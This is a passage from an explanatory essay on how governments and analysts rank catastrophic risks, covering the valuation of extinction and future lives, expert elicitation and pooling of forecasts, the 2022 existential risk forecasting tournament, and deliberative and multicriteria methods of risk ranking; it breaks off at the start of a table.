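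But a price based on small risks is a poor guide to enormous ones. People's willingness to pay €50 to make a flood slightly less deadly doesn't show how they would value the loss of half their country. At €5 million each, the deaths of everyone alive would cost €40 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. No society could pay that, and no economy would remain to give the sum meaning. Lost confidence in the state is hard to price for a different reason: people can at least consider paying for a flood defence, but they have little experience of paying for slightly more trustworthy courts, so officials must largely set the price themselves.

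### Are some harms incommensurable?

Some philosophers deny that a common scale exists. They argue that some harms are incommensurable, meaning that no single measure captures how bad both are, which is a stronger claim than that comparing them is difficult or distasteful. In *The Morality of Freedom*, the philosopher Joseph Raz used a test that can distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. Suppose an official cannot say whether a bloodless dictatorship would be worse than a pandemic that kills 300,000 people. If the two were equally bad, a pandemic that killed 301,000 would have to be worse than the dictatorship. Yet the official may still be unable to say which is worse. In that case the original two harms were not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent the official's view, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

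Citizens may also object on moral grounds that a government has no right to trade political freedom for lower losses elsewhere. An official who gives a dictatorship 100 points and political harm a weight of 0.2 implies that enough economic damage would be worse, and those citizens would reject that whatever the scores and weights.

Defenders of MCDA reply that any choice implies a trade-off. Suppose £100 million could either save an expected 20 lives from pandemics or reduce the chance of a takeover by 1 in 10,000. A government that spends the money on pandemics acts as if preventing a takeover is worth no more than saving 200,000 lives (20 × 10,000). It has made that judgment even if no minister states it, and a written weight would at least let parliament object.

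A government has to choose which harms to spend money on preventing, but this does not show that its choices measure a real common value. A minister who cannot compare two harms may still have to fund one programme, just as a person may have to choose between two careers without thinking either is better. The government might also choose differently next year for no good reason, and one decision sets only an upper limit on the value of preventing a takeover.

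Giving political freedom absolute priority removes the need for an exchange rate between freedom and lives, but it means that the slightest increase in the chance of a takeover outweighs any number of deaths. Few people who say freedom comes first would accept that, so most of them do make trade-offs, though perhaps only within wide limits. If an official will say only that a dictatorship is worse than 10,000 deaths and less bad than ten million, the analyst can calculate the ranking at both ends. If the order is the same, the official need not be more precise. If it changes, politicians should decide, and the analyst should not pick a middle number for them. Multicriteria mapping goes further and lets each participant use different criteria as well as different weights.

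### Extinction and people not yet born

Human extinction can make every other entry in a ranking look negligible. On a straight-line scale that ends at eight billion deaths, a pandemic that kills eight million people gets a value of 0.1 out of 100. Suppose the scale also counts future generations, and humanity would otherwise last another 800,000 years, with eight billion people alive in each 80-year lifetime. Extinction would then mean the loss of about 80 trillion future lives, and the pandemic's value would fall to 0.00001. Swing weighting would also give the other criteria very little weight, because almost nothing compares with a swing from no deaths to the loss of 80 trillion lives.

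If extinction is counted as the loss of 80 trillion present and future lives, it can dominate a ranking even after losses are multiplied by their probability. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people would mean an expected loss of five million. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on tiny probabilities of extinction, the estimates for which analysts have the least evidence.

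Whether to count those 80 trillion people is a question in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On one view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill eight billion people and destroy what they care about, but the absence of future generations would make it little or no worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit disagreed. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone would end human history, most of which might still be to come.

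An analyst can discount future lives so that they count less than present ones. In the invented example, about 100 million people are born each year. If each year's births count 1% less than those of the year before, all future people together count as about 10 billion, which is close to the number alive today. But a person born in 500 years would then count less than a hundredth as much as one born now, and the date of a person's birth does not seem to affect the value of their life. A better reason for a discount is that humanity may die out from some other cause. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year, future people would count as about 100 billion, so extinction would still be more than ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

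A value function that flattens at the top also keeps the scores of smaller catastrophes from being negligible next to those of the largest. On a logarithmic scale, however, an increase from eight million deaths to 80 million is as bad as an increase from 800 million to eight billion, which hardly anyone believes.

None of these adjustments is neutral, so an analyst who ranks extinction alongside ordinary emergencies should publish at least two rankings, one for harm to people now alive and one that includes future generations. A ministry that plans for the next five years can reasonably use the first if it discloses that choice. In the second, an irreversible takeover should rank near extinction even if it kills few people, because it too would affect every future generation.

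## How far can expert probabilities of catastrophe be trusted?

Nobody can get the probability of human extinction directly from the historical record, so many published estimates rely on judgment. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on the likelihood of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and related catastrophes. In 45% of them, including every source on AI, the estimate relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or other people, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument.

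Unaided judgment is unreliable even for more familiar dangers. In de Wit's *Security risk assessment* (2024), security professionals estimated likelihoods for several real cases, and people with comparable expertise reached very different answers from the same information. The professionals had detailed information for only about half of the assessments they made at work but felt confident about most of them, and their overconfidence seemed to grow with experience. Expert elicitation is meant to reduce such errors by controlling what experts see before they answer, how they answer and how much each answer counts.

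### Delphi and IDEA

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same questions to a panel, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and asks people with extreme answers to justify them. The experts may revise their estimates, and the process can continue for several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, who can then back down without embarrassment.

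In an invented example, four experts give a pandemic a 5% chance and a fifth gives it 20%. The fifth explains that she included laboratory accidents, which the others had forgotten, and they raise their estimates to 10%. Delphi is supposed to produce this kind of convergence. But the final numbers would look the same if the four had raised their estimates because they disliked disagreeing with her. Beard and colleagues warn that some participants adjust their answers to avoid upsetting a consensus, and that discussion can push a group towards its most extreme views.

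In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then discuss their differences directly, which exposes missing evidence and misunderstandings about the question. Each gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these with a formula. The protocol does not aim for consensus, so any remaining disagreement is still visible in the individual estimates.

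The way a facilitator asks the question can matter as much as the number of rounds. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. When they initially disputed that this could happen, Manheim challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked what properties such a disease would need. After that, most gave fairly similar estimates. Only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. A simple questionnaire might have recorded estimates of zero from experts who had barely considered the question. But Manheim's approach could also have biased the answers upwards, since imagining an event in detail makes it seem more likely.

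In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend Delphi to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They also advise these companies never to rely on a single technique.

### Weighting experts by their performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into them, from the lowest interval to the highest.

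The analyst measures the mismatch between these expected shares, pⱼ, and the actual shares, sⱼ:

I = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ), summed over the four intervals

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. For N questions, the analyst calculates it by treating 2N × I as a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could easily be right by giving uselessly wide ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

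Suppose two experts answer 20 calibration questions. If an expert were perfectly calibrated, 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers would fall in the four intervals. Expert A's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, which give a calibration score of about 0.97. Expert B's are 6, 4, 4 and 6, so 12 of the 20 answers fell outside B's ranges when only two should have. B's score is about 0.000001. Even if B's ranges are much narrower than A's, B will have practically no influence on the result.

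Beard and colleagues cite several studies in which Cooke's weighting predicted more accurately than a simple average, but researchers have disputed how to test it. The answers to the questions of interest may not be known for decades, so most tests use the calibration questions. Using the same questions to set the weights and to test them favours Cooke's method. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He left out one question at a time, set the weights using the others, and found no clear advantage over equal weights.

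Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair in the opposite direction, because it raises the weight of experts who did badly on that question just before the analyst tests the group on it. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test, covering 33 studies, that set aside groups of questions instead of one at a time. Performance weighting still usually did better. This is encouraging evidence for performance weighting, although Cooke invented the method.

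These results do not show that the method works for catastrophes, because the calibration questions have to resemble the question of interest. An analyst could test AI experts on short-term technical milestones, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to establish how skill at forecasting these milestones relates to skill at forecasting the distant future. They also describe an attempt to judge experts on sea-level rise by their consistency, in which researchers asked the same question two years apart and did not let the experts consult their first answers. But an expert who changes an estimate may have been guessing or may have learned something in the meantime.

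### How the pooling rule changes the answer

If the analyst doesn't weight the experts, a rule for combining their estimates still has to be chosen. Suppose four experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 10.3% and the median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is 5.5%. A third rule uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts it back into a probability:

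O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = O/(1 + O)

For the four estimates this gives 2.6%, about a quarter of the mean. The rules also react differently when a single expert leaves the panel or becomes more extreme:

| Rule | Original estimates | Without the 30% estimate | With 0.1% changed to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.3% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

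The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest estimate and barely changes if a low estimate is one in a million rather than one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to that difference, so one very confident sceptic can lower it a great deal, and a single estimate of zero reduces it to zero. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if the analyst thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all four have made noisy estimates of the same quantity and their errors multiply the odds up or down.

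The choice of rule for combining expert estimates can reverse a ranking. If all four experts give a second catastrophe a 4% chance, the first catastrophe ranks higher by the mean or the median but lower by the geometric mean of odds. Analysts should therefore publish the individual estimates and check whether the ranking stays the same under a different rule.

The Good Judgment Project, whose data Friedman and his co-authors used, also "extremized" its pooled forecasts, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Extremizing moves a forecast away from 50%, for instance by raising the odds to a power greater than one. A power of 1.5 lowers the 2.6% in the example to about 0.4%. The reasoning is that if several people hold different pieces of evidence and all lean the same way, the combined evidence is stronger than any one of them realises.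 *Research summary prediction polling*, a forum post, reports that the project's aggregation algorithm was 35% more accurate than an unweighted average. But experts on extinction mostly share the same scant evidence and arguments, so the case for extremizing their forecasts is much weaker.

Multiplying pooled estimates of separate steps may also give a misleading result. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 40% and 10% respectively. Multiplying the two medians, 50% and 10%, gives a 5% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's two estimates first gives 0.9%, 20% and 1%, with a median of 1%.

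### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to apply good forecasting practice to these questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, about half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or extinction risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others with good arguments.

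The Forecasting Research Institute defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The table shows median forecasts for the period up to 2100, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the discussion below it, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

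| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. In relative terms, though, the experts' estimate of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so the disagreement was not specific to AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological dangers. This kind of general pessimism or optimism might not change a ranking, because it raises or lowers all the estimates together.

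The ranking still depends on the threshold. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The ranking also depends on who is asked. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord judged engineered pandemics about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe over the next century. Ord also counted irreversible disasters that leave survivors, but this probably doesn't explain a reversal of that size.

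Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions where they did not expect the results to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

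The format may partly explain this. Participants said that experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, when many had lost energy, and that written comments were a poor way to settle complicated disagreements. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive version that the Forecasting Research Institute tried in 2023. Eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly by video. By the end they understood each other's arguments better, but most of their disagreement remained.

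Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members treat preventing extinction as a priority. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually concerned about extinction, so their median should not be read as the view of their professions.

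The wording of a question can affect estimates far more than the difference between the groups does. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction a probability about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought wording would affect the tournament's participants less, since most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probability. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change how catastrophes rank.

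### What the first results showed

By 2025 researchers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. In 2026 the institute concluded from newer benchmark results that the median expert was probably still substantially underestimating AI progress.

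The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Both groups had expected it to become much cheaper by 2024, with median forecasts of $4.50 per kilogram from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both hydrogen and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

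Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. This weakens the common argument that superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk deserve more trust because superforecasters generally beat experts. A comment on the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the best-known evidence for that claim came from comparing groups whose forecasts researchers had pooled in different ways. In the tournament, individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

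The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of views on extinction as the least accurate quarter. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe.

Underestimating AI's abilities also doesn't necessarily mean underestimating its danger, because more capable AI could be well controlled. But the superforecasters thought the two were connected. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when asked to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. By their reasoning, faster progress should raise their original forecast of 0.38%, perhaps above 1.5%.

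### Why calibration is hard to test for rare events

A researcher can check a forecaster who often says "70%" by seeing whether about 70% of those events happened. The same check for catastrophes requires far more cases than anyone has. Suppose an event has not occurred in 300 independent cases. If its true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. The researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Forecasts of 0.5% and 0.001% would both be consistent with this record. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an occurrence.

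Real cases are rarely independent. Three hundred forecasts about nuclear war in the same decade would depend on the decisions of the same few governments, so they might provide little more information than one. The record on extinction is also biased, because no researcher could be alive to study a past in which humanity had died out.

Common scoring rules also give little incentive to distinguish between small probabilities. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.01% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.0001, the same penalty as for a forecast of 49% when the true chance is 50%. But only the first error matters much for a ranking, because it makes a risk look 100 times smaller than it is.

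Waiting to see whether forecasts come true isn't practical either. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. In a prediction market, people trade on an outcome and profit if they are right, but nobody could collect winnings after human extinction. Beard and colleagues therefore suggest markets on related events, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. They also describe Gordon Woo's argument that analysts should count near misses. If the chance of an asteroid of a certain size hitting the Earth is 0.4% a year, there is a 67% chance of no strike in a century, so an analyst who counted only strikes would probably set the rate too low. Counting close passes too would give a better estimate. This works well for asteroids because their orbits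 obey known laws, but it is harder to know how close a nuclear crisis came to war.

### Beard and colleagues' review, and Baum's reply

Expert judgment could be unreliable and still be the best method available. Beard and colleagues compared ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for decisions and communication. They rated each from "very low" to "high" and called the exercise informal. The table shows seven of the ten.

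| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey averages | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting by performance or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi, IDEA and similar procedures | Medium/high | Medium | Low | Medium |
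| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Simple models can be as subjective as opinions. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the danger from influenza research that makes viruses more transmissible. Both used the same model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. They differed because they used different inputs, which people had to estimate from limited data.

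Beard and colleagues found that no method was best on every criterion, but they wanted researchers to use structured procedures much more. As of 2020, nobody had used one such procedure, Delphi, to estimate an existential risk numerically, although researchers have since run a Delphi study on AI. Beard and colleagues especially criticized researchers who kept repeating poorly supported numbers when better ones existed, or who gave a precise figure without stating its uncertainty. Explaining the reasoning behind an estimate takes little effort, and they thought researchers often left it out because it might expose them to criticism.

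Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied the same year. He noticed that the methods with the best ratings for quality were generally the hardest to use. In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, his summary of the reply, he warned that quick estimates are tempting and that their flaws are easy to overlook. He also separated two probabilities that experts often run together:

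P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that its harm then exceeds the chosen threshold, such as the collapse of civilisation. Estimating each requires different knowledge. A specialist in deterrence may estimate P₁ well but know little about how survivors would grow food. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a forum post about Baum's paper, adds that the threshold is uncertain, since nobody knows how much destruction would make recovery impossible.

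Baum's formula makes the tournament's numbers easier to question. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, against about 18% of AI catastrophes. These figures are rough, because medians do not combine exactly, but they raise a specific question: why would an AI catastrophe be so much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction?

Baum also doubted that a number is always necessary. He argued that an action that reduces a danger and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the probability, and that many decision-makers learn more from the analysis than from the number. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but argued that researchers could easily improve on both. This seems right for the weakest estimates, since an analyst can publish a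 range and the reasons for it in an afternoon, without assembling a panel. Baum's point about actions with no drawbacks is less useful for ranking, because any action that uses up a limited budget leaves less money for the others.

### Should an unprecedented event have a probability?

Some critics think better procedures would not solve the problem. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that a probability has a clear meaning only when people can list the possible outcomes and have some basis for comparing them, as in a card game or a stable insurance market. In their view, major historical events rarely meet these conditions. For example, nobody could have estimated the probability that the wheel would be invented, because anyone able to describe it well enough to do so would already have invented it.

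Kay and King also discuss the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. President Obama's advisers gave him widely different probabilities that bin Laden was in the building. Kay and King thought these figures obscured the fact that nobody knew. They want decision-makers to ask what is going on, test competing explanations and choose plans that would work in many possible futures.

Supporters of probabilities reply, much as defenders of MCDA do about weights, that the judgment is made even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a £100 million programme would halve the probability of a catastrophe that would do £10 trillion of damage. On expected loss, the programme is worth its cost if the original probability is above 0.002%. A minister who thinks it would work but rejects it as poor value is acting as if the probability were lower. One who says only that the risk is unknowable may in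 practice treat it as zero. Beard and colleagues argue similarly that setting priorities and trading one risk against another require estimates of how large the risks are.

Both sides have a point. Kay and King's wheel example is a problem for anyone who wants to list every way AI could cause a disaster, but less of a problem for outcomes that people can define without knowing the cause, such as the death of 10% of humanity within five years. But a clear definition does not supply evidence, and the tournament showed that well-informed people can study the same arguments for months and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of eight.

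The minister may not need an exact probability. In the example, the choice depends only on whether the probability is above or below 0.002%, and an expert who can't choose between 0.1% and 5% can still say it is above. Ranking requires more precision. If the plausible range is 0.1% to 5% for one catastrophe and 0.5% to 2% for another equally harmful one, an analyst can't tell from these ranges which risk is larger, and reporting only the midpoints would imply an order that the evidence doesn't support.

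## Can risks be ranked by structured discussion instead of a formula?

When people dispute the probabilities and weights that a formula needs, a government can instead ask a group to rank the risks through discussion. In this method, called deliberative ranking, participants read a standard summary of each risk, rank the risks on their own, discuss their reasons and then rank the risks again.

American environmental agencies tried looser versions first. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that officials too often considered environmental risks in isolation and reacted to political perceptions instead of the actual danger. States and cities then began to compare their environmental problems. Vermonters who answered an informal survey worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas. But a committee of citizens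 who studied the same problems for a year ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the highest risks and drinking water in the middle. The state's budget was much closer to the survey than to the committee's ranking.

### The Carnegie Mellon method

Most of these early rankings were hard to compare or check. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that the rankings' categories and attributes varied widely and that nobody had assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible. They developed a fixed procedure and a test case at Carnegie Mellon University. The test case was a fictitious middle school with 22 risks to its students' health and safety.

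Experts begin by defining the risks. The method's developers recommend categories that match the organisations responsible for managing each risk, rather than categories based on source, such as power plants, or effect, such as lung disease. A fire service can act more easily on a ranking that lists fires than on one that lists burns and smoke inhalation.

The experts then choose the attributes on which to describe every risk, such as average deaths per year, deaths in the worst single event, and how far people can control their own exposure. This choice already involves value judgments. Fischhoff and Willis note in *Adolescent Vulnerability* that measuring harm in years of life lost instead of deaths draws more attention to dangers that kill young people, such as accidents.

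Next, the experts write a four-page summary sheet for each risk. The first page has a table of all the attributes, and the other three explain how the harm occurs, who is exposed and what people are already doing about it. Because every sheet has the same format, participants can easily compare two risks on any attribute.

Participants read the sheets and make a first ranking. They also state how much each attribute matters to them, and the researchers use these answers to compute a second ranking, much as in MCDA. The second ranking is meant to make participants think, and they are free to reject it. Suppose a participant has ranked a chemical leak above influenza, but her stated priorities imply the opposite order. She may move the leak down if she realises that it seemed worse only because she had just read about one, or leave it where it is if she realises that she cares more about frightened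 parents than she had said.

The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking, while a facilitator asks for reasons and encourages everyone to speak. Afterwards each participant makes a final individual ranking, which can differ from the group's.

### How much participants agree

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on the school risks with 218 risk managers. For both individuals and groups, the rankings people made directly were reasonably consistent with the computed ones. Individuals and groups also produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about the importance of the attributes. This can happen when one risk is worse than another on nearly every attribute, since almost any weights then give the same order. A pandemic and a bloodless takeover are harder to rank, because each is far worse than the other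 on some kinds of harm.

Other researchers later tested whether the method would work in another culture. In *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010), five groups of eight or nine people in China ranked ten environmental hazards. The table shows the average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The ranges cover several groups.

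| Application | First rankings | Final rankings |
|---|---|---|
| School risks, US risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Health and ecological risks | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Environmental hazards, China | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Homeland security hazards, US public | 0.15–0.44 | 0.54–0.77 |

Participants also liked the process. The risk managers rated their satisfaction with their group's ranking at 4.76 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Satisfaction matters if officials want the public to accept a ranking, but people can enjoy a good discussion and still produce a poor ranking.

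### From hurricanes to nuclear terrorism

In his dissertation *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* and in later work with Henry Willis, Russell Lundberg applied the method to ten hazards that the US Department of Homeland Security must manage. The researchers reviewed more than 400 technical reports and described each hazard on 17 attributes, with low, best and high estimates where the data allowed. In autumn 2012, 26 members of the public ranked the hazards in three workshops of five to six hours each. The table lists the hazards in order of expected deaths. It also shows each hazard's place in the average of the final individual rankings, and the highest and lowest place that any of the three groups gave it.

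| Hazard | Place by expected deaths | Place by individual rankings | Places given by the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 2 | 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Hurricanes | 4 (tied) | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Tornadoes | 4 (tied) | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Anthrax attack | 6 | 9 | 9 to 10 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 6 | 5 to 7 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 7 | 5 to 8 |
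| Oil spill | 9 | 8 | 7 to 8 |
| Cyber attack | 10 | 10 | 9 to 10 |

Participants were more concerned about natural disasters than about terrorism. In its strategic review, the department named six main drivers of risk. Four concerned terrorism and only one concerned natural disasters. The 26 participants, most of whom had answered online adverts, were not a representative national sample, but the contrast is a good reason to ask the department to explain its emphasis.

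The final ranking was close to the ranking by expected deaths, with a correlation of 0.83. Participants also considered other harms, and half reported using at least 15 of the 17 attributes. They cared most about the greatest number of deaths in a single event. A method that reduces each risk to its expected loss would hide this figure.

The groups disagreed most about nuclear terrorism, ranking it first, third and sixth. Some participants thought it very unlikely because only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war. Others argued that weapons keep improving and that terrorists would eventually get one. Participants could not settle the argument from the summary sheet, because its estimates for this hazard had the widest range of all ten.

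Like any ordinal scale, a ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are, which a department dividing a budget needs to know. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the department ranked cross-border threats, such as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species, and added a step that put the threats on a ratio scale. This gives officials more useful information, but it again requires the numerical judgments that deliberation was supposed to avoid.

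### Why terrorism and floods resist a common number

Before the workshops, Congress had asked for an outside review of the department's risk analysis. The resulting report, the US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure. The department analysed risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which the simplest model multiplies:

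R = T × V × C

For a flood, T is the chance that the river reaches a dangerous level, V is the chance that the levee then fails, and C is the damage. With invented figures of 10% a year for T, 20% for V and $500 million for C, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

Multiplying the three terms is misleading for terrorism, because attackers respond to defences. If guards halve the chance that a bomb attack on a railway station succeeds, the calculated risk also halves. But the attackers may choose a stadium instead, so the total danger may hardly change. Better levees can also change behaviour, by encouraging people to build on the flood plain, but floods involve no attacker who can switch to a weaker target.

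The evidence for natural hazards also differs from the evidence for terrorism. According to the National Research Council, analysts had checked their models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes against real events, but nobody had tested whether the department's terrorism models were valid. Even mature estimates of natural hazards can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. Deaths are especially hard to estimate, since only about 20 U.S. river floods since 1900 had killed ten or more people.

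The National Research Council therefore recommended comparing risks without converting them to a common metric, and thought qualitative comparisons could help. It was more optimistic about using one model to compare investments, since a single protective measure might work against both storms and attacks. The department still had to set priorities across its hazards. In 2016 it asked RAND for a new assessment to identify the greatest risks, according to Domestic Preparedness.

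The Health Council of the Netherlands made an early case against using a single number in *Risk is more than just a number* (1996). Dutch environmental policy relied heavily on numerical limits, such as a maximum annual chance of one in a million that an industrial plant would kill a person at a given place nearby. The Council argued that one attribute may be enough for a routine decision, such as choosing a ventilation filter, but is rarely enough for a decision about energy supply or a new airport. It recommended a risk profile, which shows how each risk scores on several attributes. One example in the report compares four routes for an oil pipeline through the Wadden Sea by their effects on seals, birds, marsh plants, sea-bed animals and the clarity of the water.

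The Health Council warned that reducing a risk profile to a single figure could raise more questions than it answered. It accepted combined scores if the people involved agreed on how to calculate them and the analysts explained the method.

Profiles settle the order of two risks only if one is at least as bad as the other on every line. Otherwise participants still have to weigh the lines against each other, and their weights are less visible than a formula's. Deliberation therefore doesn't solve the problem that worried the National Research Council. The resulting ranking is best understood as a record of what informed people are most concerned about, which is useful to a government but doesn't measure the risks.

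### Mapping the disagreement

A single group ranking can hide serious disagreement. Suppose one member ranks three risks, from worst to least bad, as pandemic, blackout, takeover. A second ranks them blackout, takeover, pandemic, and a third ranks them takeover, pandemic, blackout. Two of the three consider the pandemic worse than the blackout, two consider the blackout worse than the takeover, and two consider the takeover worse than the pandemic, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. The Health Council of the Netherlands noted more generally that a group cannot always be rational, decisive and fair to every member at once.

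Andy Stirling, a researcher at the University of Sussex, developed multicriteria mapping to keep such differences visible. He designed it for choices between policies or technologies, and he and Sue Mayer used it in the late 1990s to study genetically modified crops. An interviewer meets each participant separately. The participant chooses the criteria, gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each one, explains the scores, and weights the criteria. A computer then calculates a range for each option from that participant's answers.

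The same steps can be applied to risks. In this invented example, higher numbers mean greater concern.

| Participant | Pandemic | National blackout | AI-assisted takeover |
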